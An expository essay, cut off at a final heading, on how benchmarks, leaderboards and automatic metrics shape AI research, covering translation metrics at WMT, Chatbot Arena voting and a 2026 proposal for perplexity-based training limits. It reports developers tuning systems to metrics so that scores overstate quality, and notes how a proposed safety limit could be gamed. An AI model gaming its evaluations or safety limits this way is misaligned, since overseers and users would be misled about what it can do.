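$$U_{\text{leaderboard}} = g(\text{rank}) \qquad U_{\text{user}} = f(\text{accuracy, cost, speed, robustness, fairness})$$

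Nobody knows the exact shape of either function, and f differs between users. The argument assumes only that moving up the ranking never lowers g, and that improving one quality while the others stay the same never lowers f. As accuracy increases, g rises in steps, staying flat until a model overtakes the one above it. For users, f rises smoothly, and every extra point of accuracy is worth something.

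In Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's example, a program that counts short sequences of words scores 78% on some task, an older kind of neural network scores 81%, and a model based on BERT leads with 92%. Suppose a team could build a light model that scores 85%. It would rank second whether it scored 82% or 91%, so improving it within that range would not change its place on the leaderboard. If only first place attracts attention, the light model would get none, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that few people will build one.

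A phone maker might prefer that model to any other. The table lists hypothetical running costs alongside the models' scores, with each unit of cost worth one point of accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Place | Running cost | Value to the phone maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-sequence counts | 78 | 4th | 1 | 77 |
| Older neural network | 81 | 3rd | 3 | 78 |
| Light model | 85 | 2nd | 4 | 81 |
| BERT-based model | 92 | 1st | 20 | 72 |

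The winner is the worst choice for the phone maker. A newspaper that sorts a few hundred articles a night on its own server might pay only 2 units to run the BERT-based model. The model would then be worth 90 to the newspaper and would be its best choice.

A high-scoring model can be useless to researchers who cannot afford to run it. GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), set records on several tasks, but most researchers could not have run a model that large themselves, and OpenAI restricted access to it. The ranking leaves out cost, and it also leaves out robustness and fairness unless the test data happens to cover them.

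Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite as evidence the leaderboard for SNLI, the inference dataset, where most of the submitted models were large and scored above 85%. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single leaderboard, and researchers might have built large models anyway to find out what they could do. The example also casts some doubt on Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's proposal that leaderboards require figures on size, speed and energy use, so that each user can weight them and re-rank the models. SNLI's leaderboard already listed each model's size, and most submissions were still large.

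Developers also built efficient models without any encouragement from leaderboards, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge. DistilBERT is 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT and keeps 97% of BERT's measured language ability. ELECTRA does about as well on GLUE as comparable models and can take a small fraction of the time to train. People who run models pay for the computers, so they had their own reasons to want efficient ones. But leaderboards add no reason to build such models, so there are probably fewer of them than users would like.

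In 2020 only a few competitions limited costs or made entrants report them. Some leaderboards now show the price of a run beside each score, which partly addresses the complaint because buyers can subtract the cost themselves, as in the table above. But if the list is sorted by score, a developer who wants to top it still benefits only from improvements that raise the model's rank.

### Publishing by score

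For an academic, the main reward for a high score is a published paper. Koch and Peterson report that a state-of-the-art result gradually replaced theoretical novelty as the requirement for acceptance at the major machine learning conferences, although it was not enough by itself.

In 2022, Church and Valia Kordoni used the term "SOTA-chasing" for papers that report a state-of-the-art number and contribute little else of lasting value. One of their examples is MRQA, a 2019 shared task on answering questions about a text, with six datasets each for training, development and testing. The call for papers mentioned transfer to new subjects, robustness and error analysis, but the task's web page led with a leaderboard and congratulated the winners.

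The organisers divided the 18 datasets only once, which was enough to find a winner, but they could have learned much more from the same material. Paid online workers had written the questions in nine of the datasets, and experts had written those in five others. Dividing the datasets in several ways might have shown whether a system trained on one kind of question could handle the other.

Church and Kordoni prefer the practice at TREC, a long-running series of document retrieval evaluations whose participants sign a form promising not to advertise their results. The overview of one TREC track grouped the entries by method and found that pretrained language models did best, followed by other neural networks and then traditional methods. That finding helps a researcher decide what to try next more than the winning team's name would. TREC also scored its entries, so the trouble at MRQA came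 from what people did with the scores.

The pressure may also favour large models. In *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues that reviewers treat size and complexity as signs of depth, so a small group with a clear idea and a cheap test struggles to publish unless it can also afford a large experiment. This is plausible and fits what Church and Kordoni describe, but both papers offer the judgement of experienced insiders. A count of good papers that reviewers rejected because of their benchmark scores would be much stronger evidence.

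### From many methods to one

Koch and Peterson argue that AI research as a whole has become an "epistemic monoculture", by which they mean that a handful of organisations, one line of research and one standard of merit dominate it. The line of research is deep learning, which uses ever larger neural networks with many layers, and the standard is predictive accuracy.

Their explanation starts with careers. If a paper needs a state-of-the-art score, the safest plan is to slightly improve the leading method. Several of the 45 people they interviewed described the same reasoning in companies. An anonymous principal scientist at Apple said that the gains from adding data and computing power might shrink, "but at least you are guaranteed", while an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable. François Chollet, who created a widely used deep learning library at Google, said that developers could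 always improve results a little by making models larger, and he expected new directions only when that stopped working.

Koch and Peterson also searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018 for keywords tied to five approaches. The number of papers on deep learning rose sharply from 2013. The number on the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank.

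The change affected how researchers presented their results. Earlier papers often included learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples. These curves gave researchers a reason to invent methods that learn from little data. According to Koch and Peterson, tables of accuracy scores have largely replaced the curves.

*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) explains that which method is better can depend on how much training data is available. Suppose method A scores 75% after 1,000 examples and 82% after a million, while method B scores 60% and then 92%. A hospital with 1,000 records of a rare disease should use A, but a benchmark with a million training examples will rank B first. A method's success can also change the standard by which people judge its rivals. Dotan and Milli argue that when a deep network won the 2012 ImageNet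 competition, the result persuaded researchers to take up deep learning and led them to test every method with plentiful data and computing power, the conditions in which deep learning does best.

Deep learning's better performance could also explain why it took over. AlexNet, the network that won in 2012, had an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than any competitor's. Its design was almost the same as that of a 1989 network, but graphics cards had made it possible to train 60 million parameters instead of about 10,000. Researchers who changed methods after seeing that result were responding sensibly to strong evidence.

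Benchmarks organised much of the field for 25 years without producing a monoculture. Koch and Peterson say that in the 1990s and 2000s, several families of methods were popular at different times, each with its own strengths. They attribute the later narrowing to benchmarks combined with huge datasets, graphics cards and corporate money. Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI research in 2022, while the US government spent a little over $6 billion. The paper counts can't separate these causes, so it would be hard to use them to show that benchmarks led the field to choose deep learning. But benchmarks probably did make researchers converge on it faster once it was winning.

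Koch and Peterson write that AI made its most dramatic progress after outsiders began to set its goals and standards, and largely because they did. They list high energy use and models that nobody can explain among the drawbacks, and they think it is impossible to say whether a monoculture produces knowledge better or worse than freer research does.

### Ideas that need time to compete

A monoculture does the most harm if it eliminates something people later need. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also at ICML, borrow the biological term exaptation, which refers to a trait that evolved for one purpose and later served another. For example, small bones in the jaws of early mammals' ancestors became part of the ear. A research idea has to survive until someone finds its later use, and Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks impose an "exaptation tax" by making this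 harder for uncompetitive ideas.

Lotfi and colleagues use machine translation as their main example. Researchers published a neural approach in 1997, but statistical systems dominated the benchmarks until neural systems became competitive around 2014. Statistical systems use existing translations to estimate how likely one phrase is to translate another. A newcomer needed a new idea and also had to match scores that rivals had spent years improving, when software and training methods were built for the statistical approach. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that a new method may have to wait until it can win almost on its first attempt.

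They concede that benchmarks did not prevent neural translation and eventually confirmed its value. It is also hard to say how much of the 17-year delay benchmarks caused, because the neural systems of 1997 lacked the computing power and data that later made them good. A lack of computing power had also held back hidden Markov models, until DARPA's speech contests ended the delay. A contest can help revive an unfashionable idea once it works, but does little to support it before then.

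Another case is the generative adversarial network, introduced in 2014, in which one neural network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. Its inventors said they were not claiming that it produced better images than existing methods. One reviewer thought the paper might not be strong enough for the conference, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. Lotfi and colleagues cite this as an example of value that scores could not measure, but it is equally an example of reviewers looking past the scores.

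All of the examples Lotfi and colleagues give eventually succeeded, so critics can object that nobody could refute a claim about ideas that disappeared. Lotfi and colleagues accept that no one can observe the lost ideas. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will turn out to matter. They also cite a study which found that the range of topics in AI research had stopped widening. The conservation comparison is a reasonable argument for keeping some variety, but it doesn't help a funder decide how much money to take away from methods that are working now.

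The proposed changes are modest and keep benchmarks. A conference could score papers under two sets of rules, one that rewards novelty and one that rewards performance, and accept the best from each. Funders could support exploratory work for a limited time and later check what came of it.

Lotfi and colleagues think the need for such measures is growing because the field's questions are changing. People can agree on whether a photograph contains a bird before they test a system, but they still dispute the standards for judging whether a system is safe or whether people can understand its workings. Researchers who compete on a safety score before settling what it should measure may just get better at whichever test became popular first.

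### The case for competing on a shared score

The statistician David Donoho has made a strong case for the present system, which Lotfi and colleagues summarise and largely accept. He calls its combination of shared data, shared code and open competition "frictionless reproducibility". A student can download the leading program, change one part and quickly test whether the change helped. Without shared code and data, the student would have to rebuild the program from a description and then argue about whether the copy was fair. The system lets thousands of people build on each other's work without coordinating or agreeing on a theory.

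Benjamin Recht, a machine learning researcher who commented on Donoho's essay, describes the same practice less favorably, as an enormous parallel search that "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible". The two descriptions are compatible, because fast comparison is valuable when there is a score to improve and of little use otherwise.

A statistician might expect competition for rank to make scores unreliable, because repeated tries on a test set leak information about the answers. The standard advice is to lock the test set away, but machine learning researchers put theirs online. More than 15,000 papers have used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks.

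Hardt, who calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", points out that model rankings hold up across datasets much better than scores do. A model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one. But popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on the much bigger ImageNet, and the ImageNet order carries over well to many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy material from the web that resembles ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

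One likely reason is that the competitors all had the same opportunity to tune. If every team's score is three points too high, the order is still right.

Hardt attributes much of this success to luck and warns that it may not last for language models. Developers train them on vast amounts of web text, so one model's training data may contain far more material resembling the test than another's, and scores are no longer inflated equally. Hardt suggests giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. Rankings that combine many tasks are less stable, and adding a few weak models to some of these rankings can change the order at the top. On chat leaderboards, some companies have also privately tested many versions of a model before publishing a score.

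Hardt's evidence shows that competition often found the more accurate design, at least in image recognition. This doesn't solve the phone maker's problem, since a correct ranking by accuracy still omits running costs. But it is strong evidence that climbing leaderboards produced more than better test-taking, and other results confirm this. Lotfi and colleagues themselves trace AlphaFold2, whose predictions of protein structure were recognized in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, back to designs first built for machine translation. Systems that came out of this competition have since solved long-open mathematical problems.

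### A score as a speed limit

Late in 2026, two AI companies disagreed publicly about using a single number for a new purpose, to decide when developers should stop and wait. The number was perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

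$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower values are better for both. Developers usually measure them after pretraining and before any further training.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity as a measure for comparing developers' models and informing shared safety standards. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI's many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If so, perplexity can be an early sign of new abilities, before anyone knows which ones to test for. An ordinary benchmark can't do this, because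 someone has to choose its questions first.

Pachocki also released OpenAI's figures, while noting that they would help competitors. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

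The essay proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and published Anthropic's loss curve in return. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game and redirect developers' effort.

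A limit on pretraining loss alone misses the effect of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for results such as solving a problem or writing working code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, so such a limit would not have distinguished them. But GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149 on a measure of general capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

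A carelessly set limit could go wrong because the loss is an average per token and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120 before dividing by the number of tokens. If one company splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their losses are 0.92 and 0.67, and a limit of 0.70 would stop only the second company. Davidmanheim (2026) makes this point in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* and reports that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any per-token limit than they are. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to dislike such a limit, though that doesn't make Kaplan's objections wrong.

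Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, but other tricks would remain. For example, a company near the limit could leave some kinds of text out of pretraining and teach the model that material afterwards.

The worry about redirected effort is harder to fix. Companies that could not lower their loss any further would have a strong reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, or to look for better training methods while they waited. Just as developers on a leaderboard can neglect running costs because the score leaves them out, companies under this limit would put more work into reinforcement learning because the limit does not cover it.

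In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among open-weight models, the capability scores of reasoning models with the same perplexity rose over time 52% as fast as those of the best such models overall, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' private models behave similarly, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, particularly once a cap has made the later stages of training the only way to improve models.

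Halving the speed would still be a large effect, and the alternatives have gaps too. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a METR researcher who prefers it to a limit on computing power, because companies keep getting better models from the same amount of computing. Pachocki's proposal allows "other measurements", and Kaplan wants to collaborate on shared ones. Adding a measure of what reinforcement learning contributes would close the largest gap, but the companies would then have to agree on how to weight it.

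## What happens when translation systems are tuned to an automatic metric?

A cap on perplexity is still a proposal, so we can only guess how it would affect developers. But developers have tuned translation systems to automatic metrics for more than 20 years, and people have judged the output of many of those systems. WMT, an annual set of shared translation tasks that began in 2006, publishes both metric scores and human judgments.

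### How BLEU scores a translation

BLEU, which IBM researchers published in 2002, was the standard metric for most of that time. It counts the word sequences that a system's translation shares with a human reference translation. Santy and Bhattacharya (2021), in *A Discussion on Building Practical NLP Leaderboards*, still called it the most commonly used measure of translation quality.

Suppose the reference is "The minister did not sign the agreement on Friday." One system writes "The minister declined to sign the agreement on Friday", which is a good paraphrase. Another drops a word and writes "The minister did sign the agreement on Friday." The calculation has four steps:

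1. Count how many of the translation's words also appear in the reference, and divide by the number of words in the translation. Do the same for runs of two, three and four words.
2. Give a word credit only as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without this rule, called clipping, a translation that repeated "the" nine times would score 9/9. The reference contains "the" twice, so it scores 2/9.
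3. Take the geometric mean of the four shares, $p_1$ to $p_4$.
4. Multiply by a brevity penalty if the translation is too short. The four shares are all forms of precision, so a system could otherwise do well by writing only the few words it was sure of.

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{penalty} \times (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4} \qquad \text{penalty} = e^{\,1 - r/c} \text{ if } c < r, \text{ otherwise } 1$$

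Here c is the length of the translation and r is the length of the reference.

| | "declined to sign" | "did sign" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 7/9 | 8/8 |
| Runs of two | 5/8 | 6/7 |
| Runs of three | 3/7 | 4/6 |
| Runs of four | 2/6 | 2/5 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.88 |
| BLEU, out of 100 | 51 | 61 |

The translation with the opposite meaning scores ten points higher. Developers normally add up the matches over a whole test set, so scoring errors like this one tend to cancel out if two systems make similar kinds of mistakes, but not if one system habitually paraphrases and the other stays close to the usual wording.

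### Tuning to BLEU

The statistical translation systems of the 2000s chose among candidate translations using a weighted sum of scores, such as how often one phrase had translated another in past data and how natural the result sounded. Franz Och's 2003 method set the weights automatically. The system translated a development set and kept a list of its highest-scoring candidates for each sentence. A program then searched for the weights that would have ranked the candidates with the best BLEU first. The system translated the set again with the new weights, repeating this until the lists stopped changing. The method probably worked as well as it did because a system with so few weights had little room to exploit flaws in BLEU.

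A metric that correlates well with human judgement is not always the best one to tune on. In *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010) tuned one system to several metrics in turn and showed the results to human judges. TER, which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, correlated well with human judgement, but the judges tended to prefer the versions tuned to BLEU over those tuned to TER.

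BLEU had more trouble comparing systems of different kinds. In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) examined a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation in which BLEU ranked sixth the entry that people ranked first. That entry was unusual because people who knew no Arabic had edited the machine's output. But Callison-Burch and colleagues also found that BLEU greatly underestimated Systran, a system built on hand-written rules, relative to statistical systems. A funder who relied on BLEU would have had a mistaken reason to stop funding rule-based systems.

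Ehud Reiter's *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgements from 34 papers. Reiter concluded that the evidence supports using BLEU for its original purpose, checking on a translation system during development, but not for judging individual texts, evaluating other kinds of language system or testing scientific hypotheses.

*To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) compared automatic metrics with 2.3 million human judgements of 4,380 translation systems. It checked how often each metric gave the higher score to whichever of two systems people preferred. BLEU did so about 75% of the time, and COMET, a newer metric, about 83%. A team choosing between an old version and a new one by BLEU alone would therefore have chosen wrongly about one time in four. The paper concluded that using BLEU alone had held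 back better models and led companies to make bad decisions about which ones to release.

### Metrics that learn from human ratings

COMET is a neural network that takes the original sentence, the translation and the reference, and predicts the score a person would give. It is trained on past human ratings, many of them from WMT. It can detect that "declined to sign" and "did not sign" are close in meaning. Later metrics of this type include xCOMET and Google's MetricX. CometKiwi is a quality estimation metric, which means it needs no reference. Developers can use such a metric on any text, including while a system is running.

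This made a new kind of tuning practical. A neural system can generate hundreds of different translations of a sentence, and the developer can keep the one that a quality estimation metric scores highest. Alternatively, minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses the candidates as references for one another. A metric such as COMET scores each candidate against all the others, and the system selects the one with the highest average score.

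*High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2022) tested MBR decoding with BLEURT, another learned metric. Human judges rated the chosen translations significantly better than the system's ordinary output, although BLEU scored them lower.

But the metric usually overestimates the gains. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024), Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag compared metric scores with human ratings. The metric used to choose the translations overestimated their quality, and so did other learned metrics, so a developer can't get an accurate score just by switching to another learned metric. People preferred translations chosen using several metrics together to those chosen using a single metric.

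Selecting the candidates that a metric scores highest also exposes the metric's weaknesses. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used MBR decoding to test COMET and found that it was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) used metrics that need no reference to select from 80,063 machine translations in 16 language pairs. These metrics scored fluent text in the wrong language above correct translations, and the selection program kept much of this wrong-language text until the researchers added a penalty for it. The texts selected with the penalty worked about as well as human references for ranking systems (a correlation with the human ranking of 0.83 against 0.82), though the researchers could check this on only six language pairs and with one metric.

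### The automatic winner of 2025

WMT's 2025 evaluation gives the clearest comparison between metrics and people. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems, including general chat models that the organisers added. The organisers first ranked the systems automatically. For most languages, this ranking gave equal weight to xCOMET, MetricX, CometKiwi and two language models used as judges, GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A. People then judged about 18 systems in each of 16 language pairs. For most pairs, they marked the errors in each translation and scored it from 0 to 100.

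Shy-hunyuan-MT, a fairly small model with 7 billion parameters, came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs. Human judges placed it level with the best in only two of those 15, English to Italian and English to Korean. The table shows some of its results. A range of places means the system was statistically tied with its neighbours, and the places include a professional human translation where there was one.

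| Languages | Place by metrics | Place by human judges | Its human score | Best machine's human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 1 | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| English to Chinese | 1 | 2–4 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| English to Czech | 1 | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Czech to German | 1 | 4–7 | 87.2 | 90.7 |
| English to Estonian | 1 | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| English to Icelandic | 1 | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
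| English to Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

The organisers think the system's training may explain the difference. Its developers had used reinforcement learning to reward translations that scored well on metrics closely related to those in the test. These were GEMBA, which uses a language model as judge, and a larger version of xCOMET. The organisers also used GEMBA, but with a different model as judge. Kocmi and colleagues saw similar falls for other entries, at least some of which had used metrics in training or to choose among candidate translations.

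The organisers, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), released the automatic results in August in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. They warned that some entrants had optimised for the metrics used in the ranking, which could inflate their scores. They combined several metrics to reduce this effect, but noted that learned metrics tend to agree with one another and that some teams had used GEMBA as a reward.

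The Laniqo entry used both MBR decoding and quality estimation to select its output. On English to Czech, it had the second-highest xCOMET score of all the systems, but human judges ranked it between 17th and 19th out of 20.

### Egyptian Arabic

Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 3.2 in Egyptian Arabic, which is surprisingly low for a competent system translating into a major language. Kocmi and colleagues observed that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, when the task asked for the Egyptian dialect. Many Egyptians could have read the result, so the score probably reflects a failure to follow the instructions more than unreadable text. Quality estimation metrics usually aren't given the requested language, so they would tend to miss this error. The table compares six of the systems.

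| System | CometKiwi | xCOMET | GPT-4.1 as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.534 | 0.265 | 84.1 | 77.0 |
| Command A | 0.533 | 0.238 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.552 | 0.267 | 84.5 | 60.6 |
| CommandA-WMT | 0.621 | 0.311 | 75.4 | 34.6 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.388 | 75.0 | 3.2 |
| Wenyiil | 0.650 | 0.337 | 73.3 | 1.4 |

CometKiwi ranks these six systems in nearly the reverse of the human order. Apart from Gemini, GPT-4.1 ranks them in the same order as people did, probably because its instructions named the target language. However, it was also scoring its own translations, and it gave 75 to a system that people gave 3.2. The three learned metrics easily outweighed GPT-4.1's scores in the combined ranking.

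CommandA-WMT is a version of Command A that its developers tuned for the competition. They trained it on pairs of better and worse translations and selected its output by MBR decoding. People judged both versions in eight language pairs, so this is the closest the results come to a before-and-after test. The tuned version had a better automatic rank in all eight pairs. Its human score was higher in six, with the largest gain in translation into Czech, from 76.4 to 82.6. The score was about a point lower for Czech to German, and for translation into Egyptian Arabic it fell from 74.0 to 34.6.

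So the original model could write Egyptian Arabic, and the tuned one often didn't. Most likely, the tuning pushed the model towards formal Arabic without lowering its metric scores. The developers also added synthetic training data, which may have contributed.

The automatic ranking also nearly kept the better version out of the human evaluation. The organisers could not afford to have people judge every system, so they used the metrics to decide which ones to leave out. In Egyptian Arabic, Command A was 15th of 37 in Kocmi and colleagues' preliminary list, and the system in 16th place, a tenth of a point behind, did not get a human evaluation. Human evaluators ranked Command A second among the machine translation systems.

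### Gains that people confirmed

In most of the languages where people judged both versions of Command A, human scores rose along with metric scores. This is evidence against the idea that tuning to a metric generally makes translations worse.

Shy-hunyuan-MT is evidence against the strong form of the claim. It ranked first on automatic metrics in 13 language pairs that people also scored on a 100-point scale. In eight of those pairs, people scored it within 3.5 points of the best machine system, usually a much larger commercial model. It was also the best of the "constrained" systems, which had to be small and openly available, in 10 language pairs. It was very good, though not as good as its automatic scores suggested. When a researcher re-evaluated translations of 40 English-to-Serbian documents, counting both errors and passages that were especially idiomatic, Shy-hunyuan-MT finished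 in the top three of nine translations, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and the human translator.

Algharb's developers went further, training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on preferences between translations and using both MBR decoding and quality estimation to choose its output. Human evaluators ranked it first among all systems on English to Chinese, with a score of 88.4. A Qwen model 17 times its size, which the organisers ran without its reasoning mode, scored 84.0. In this case the automatic metrics had underrated Algharb, placing it below Shy-hunyuan-MT.

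The *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* also include a study of Direct Quality Optimization, which trains a translation model to produce translations that a quality estimation metric scores highly. Human evaluation confirmed that the translations improved. The model improved in all its languages even when the researchers applied the training to only some of them, which would be surprising if it had only learned to exploit the metric's quirks in those languages.

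These cases suggest that tuning helps when the metric can detect the errors a system might make, and does serious harm when it can't. Developers therefore need to know which errors a metric misses before they tune to it, and the Egyptian results show how much it can miss. Separately, the metrics exaggerate the winner's lead, which misleads buyers even when the translations are good.

Human scores aren't exact either. On English to Japanese, the average correlation between WMT's annotators was only 0.28. In *Hy-MT3*, the Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026) had 10 professional annotators score the same 651 translations between English and Chinese. Their scores for a single translation typically varied by about 16 points. For pairs of translations of the same text, an average annotator's scores agreed with the experts' final verdict only 54.7% of the time. Averages over hundreds of passages are much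 more reliable, but a difference of a point or two between systems still means little. The falls in Icelandic and Egyptian Arabic are far too large to be explained by disagreement between annotators.

### Old metrics and new judges

By 2026 the learned metrics had lost much of their advantage. *Hy-MT3* quotes results from WMT's 2026 shared task on evaluating translation quality. The first column of figures shows how well each metric agreed with people about which of two systems was better and how certain the difference was. The second shows how well it agreed with them about individual translations. In both columns, 1 means perfect agreement.

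| Metric | Agreement on systems | Agreement on single translations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF (shared runs of letters) | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU (BLEU on pieces of words) | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| COMET, 2022 version | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| xCOMET | 0.822 | 0.540 |

A version of BLEU is now better than COMET for comparing systems, the reverse of what Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues found in 2021. This may be partly because developers tuned their systems to COMET and not to BLEU, making COMET less reliable, but the test changed too. According to the task description for WMT26 (2026), systems also had to follow instructions about matters such as formality and terminology, which metrics like COMET were not designed to check. The organisers encouraged translators to write references by editing machine output, which could favour metrics that count shared words.

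It is also unsafe to rely on chrF alone. *REBEAL* (2026) tested the effect of mistakes in the references, using nine translation systems. When the references contained wrong names, chrF reversed the order of 8 of the 36 pairs of systems, while xCOMET and MetricX reversed 2 or 3.

Many developers have moved to language models as judges. Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) explains that it uses them because xCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human evaluation. Learned metrics also do badly with jokes. In *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), a study of memes in Russian texts, a human evaluator preferred the English translations that a model wrote using an analysis of the meme. Three learned metrics tended to rank these translations among the worst and those written without the analysis among the best.

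Language-model judges may have their own biases. In *Hy-MT3*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was one of two judges, and the translations it wrote in reasoning mode got the highest average score of any system. When an OpenAI model judged the same translations with a different method, they came fourth. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) found that their judge gave an average rank of 1.3 to human translators who had edited a machine's draft and 13.3 to those who had worked from scratch. Editing may have produced better translations, or the judge may favour text that began as machine output. Kim and colleagues write that they can't interpret the pattern without human judgements.

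Developers are already tuning their systems to these judges. Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers did so in 2025, and Tencent says it built its new judge partly to guide model development. WMT26's organisers therefore planned not to publish an automatic ranking in advance or use one to decide which systems people would evaluate. They intended to have people evaluate every entry except those that were obviously broken.

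## What happens when chat models are tuned to user votes?

In machine translation, human judges revealed the effects of tuning systems to automatic metrics. On a chat leaderboard, human votes are the metric, so when developers tune a model to win votes, there is no obvious separate measure to check them against.

The best-known of these leaderboards is Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in April 2023. They later renamed it LMArena, and it is now called Arena. It has more than 5 million users a month by its own count.

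### From votes to a ranking

A visitor types any question, and the site picks two models and shows their answers, labeled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation with both. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the four voting buttons that end the conversation: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't influence the result.

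Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain why they expected votes to capture what fixed tests miss. Many requests to a chat model have no single right answer, and the questions in a fixed test can end up in a model's training data. A voter can reward anything he or she notices, including a helpful question about which day a traveller wants to fly, which earned an ATIS system no credit. The site asks voters to compare answers because thousands of strangers would never agree on what a numerical score means.

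The Bradley–Terry model turns these votes into scores. On the scale that the leaderboard uses, if models A and B have scores $R_A$ and $R_B$, then

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If A has 1300 points and B has 1200, the exponent is −0.25. 10 to that power is 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of the votes that aren't ties. With a lead of 10 points, A should win only 51.4%.

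A computer searches for the set of scores that makes the actual votes most likely. These scores are fairer than each model's share of wins, because facing mostly weak opponents inflates a model's share. They also allow comparisons between models that never met. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C, the formula predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time.

Chiang and colleagues checked the votes by having Berkeley graduate students judge a random sample of the same battles. The students didn't know which models had written the answers, and they spent three to five minutes on each battle, looking up facts with a search engine. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

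| Share of battles won by GPT-4-Turbo | Visitors | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Llama-2-13B | 81.2% | 89.4% | 86.9% |
| Against GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% | 89.4% |

The visitors chose the same winner as the students, but by a smaller margin. If visitors often miss factual errors, a model whose main strength is accuracy will get less credit than it deserves.

### Length, formatting and tone

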